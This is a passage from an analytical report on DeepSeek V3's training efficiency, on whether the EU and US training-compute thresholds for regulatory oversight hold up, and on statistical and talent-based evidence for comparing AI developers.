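The performance effect also weakens when a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A similar ceiling may have made V3 look closer to its American rivals on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which their scores were nearly equal.

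### Did V3 discredit legal compute thresholds?

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An executive order President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. V3 and R1 each took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one.

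The case against the European threshold is that it put weaker models above the line and stronger ones below it. Llama 3.1 405B was above the threshold and V3 was below, although V3 did better on most benchmarks. The problem got worse in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Mistral Large, a French model from early 2024 trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 121.

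Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models regulators should test. A developer can calculate its training compute before a run starts, when there is no model to test. If the largest investors reach new capabilities first, the threshold will cover the first model with each new danger. V3 fits this defence, because OpenAI had released comparable models months earlier. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of large investors to deal with the worst risks "at least for a time", but they also expect smaller developers to eventually reach the same capabilities while staying below the threshold.

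A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Because the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year, it soon covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months. Meanwhile, if algorithms improve threefold a year, then after three years a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the capable models trained with less compute.

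Most proposals concern the first problem. Before a September 2025 meeting of EU member states, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. A rebuttal would help the developer of a large but weak model, but it would do nothing about a strong model below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

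The Act, as passed in 2024, also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. This provision addresses cases like V3 more directly, and it requires regulators to test models as well as count FLOP. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models on 2 August 2026. It can also restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

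### V3 among models of similar size

A single case can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that no developer can match Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the compute, but it cannot show what developers with that much compute usually achieve. DeepSeek became famous because its models were good, so studying only DeepSeek leaves out the laboratories that used similar chips with less success.

The table lists some models from Epoch AI's data that answer directly, as V3 does, and came out between September 2024 and April 2025. The first six used similar amounts of compute, and the last, from OpenAI, used far more.

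| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute, 10^24 FLOP | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.8 | 129.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 6.9 | 126.9 |
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March 2025 | 2.3 | 130.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 | 132.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 4.1 | 129.8 |
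| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 380 | 137.2 |

V3 scored almost 7 points above the median of the five other models trained with similar compute. The best models without reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year, so V3 was more than a year ahead of what we would expect from its compute. The original December 2024 version may have had a somewhat smaller lead, because Epoch AI gives a single score to that version and a March 2025 revision.

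The lag formula fails for GPT-4.5, which took about 110 times as much compute as V3. That gap should have put V3 21 months behind, but V3 came out two months earlier and scored almost the same. GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's best model, though, as the company's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3.

V3's success was also repeatable. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from April 2025, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and equalled R1's score of 139.3. An updated version reached 145.3 in July. Alibaba could read DeepSeek's papers, so we can't infer from its results how likely any Chinese laboratory was to build something like V3 in 2024.

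### Evidence from 809 models

The broadest comparison of developers comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on the benchmark MMLU-Pro for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

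The period effect captures methods that everyone adopted, the developer effect captures a developer's own advantage, and the remainder captures what is particular to one model. Under the equation, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With equal compute, two such models would score about 65% and 35%.

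With so much variation, a laboratory can look unusually efficient by chance. Suppose ten laboratories have equal compute and equally good methods on average, and their results vary with the same 41-fold spread, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best of the ten will typically look about nine times as efficient as the average. V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B was about tenfold. This does not prove that DeepSeek was lucky, because the 41-fold spread includes many small and specialised models, and developers plan large training runs more carefully. If the spread were only 5-fold, the best of ten would look about 2.6 times as efficient as the average.

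DeepSeek had the lowest average compute efficiency of the ten major developers in the full sample. It was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error gives a range of about 0.6 to 8 times. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, DeepSeek was an estimated seven times as efficient as Meta, which is closer to what a direct comparison of V3 and Llama 3.1 405B suggests. Both results are imprecise because there are so few models per company.

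Compute mattered more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. Methods mattered more below the frontier, where the compute major developers needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold during the study. These two findings correspond to Pilz and colleagues' performance and access effects.

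The frontier result relies partly on outsiders' guesses about closed models. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure and the same equation, compute would still account for most of GPT-4.5's gain over Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues also reach the same conclusion when they leave out the guessed figures. A more serious limit is that they excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering, so their results apply to V3 but not to R1. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though it was still the largest factor.

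### Adding people, papers and tests

Compute leaves so much unexplained that analysts also look at other indicators. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. The United States had produced 50 notable models to China's 30 and led in private investment, while China accounted for 41% of the most influential papers. An analyst would have expected a much wider gap based on investment alone, and might have put China ahead based on papers alone.

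*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, is the most detailed study of DeepSeek's staff. Zegart and Johnston identified 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and traced most of their careers in a public database of research. Of the 201 with known employers or universities, 111 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one. A core team of 31 had worked on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator" that America's advantage in talent is eroding.

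Citation counts give some reason to doubt that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced researchers. The median member of its core team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited in OpenAI's safety report on o1. But this compares DeepSeek's most established group with OpenAI's full list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

The career data probably contain errors too. They list Boston Children's Hospital among the authors' current employers and count Liang among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he has run companies in China since 2015. The database may have confused researchers with the same name.

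A June 2026 Hoover Institution update covers seven papers and their 356 authors. The share with entirely Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5%, and all 31 core members were still contributing. Median citations had risen to 681, partly because other researchers often cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Citations counted after a success are therefore a poor guide to what an analyst could have known before it.

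The core team's stability is more useful, since anyone could have checked it in the author lists as the papers came out. But Zegart and Johnston did not study other Chinese labs. Alibaba or Baidu may have had equally experienced teams, in which case talent would not explain why DeepSeek did better in 2024.

Analysts can estimate a developer's efficiency from papers and independent tests, but not from a chip count alone. If a model is open-weight, outsiders can calculate its training compute and test its capability. Together, these results give the developer's b in the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. An analyst could have done this with DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024 and then asked how good a model the company could train with 2,048 H800s in two months.

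Such a forecast would still have missed R1, because reinforcement learning for reasoning changed how much capability a developer could get from a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that extending the trend in the best models' scores from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a record that year was a reasoning model.
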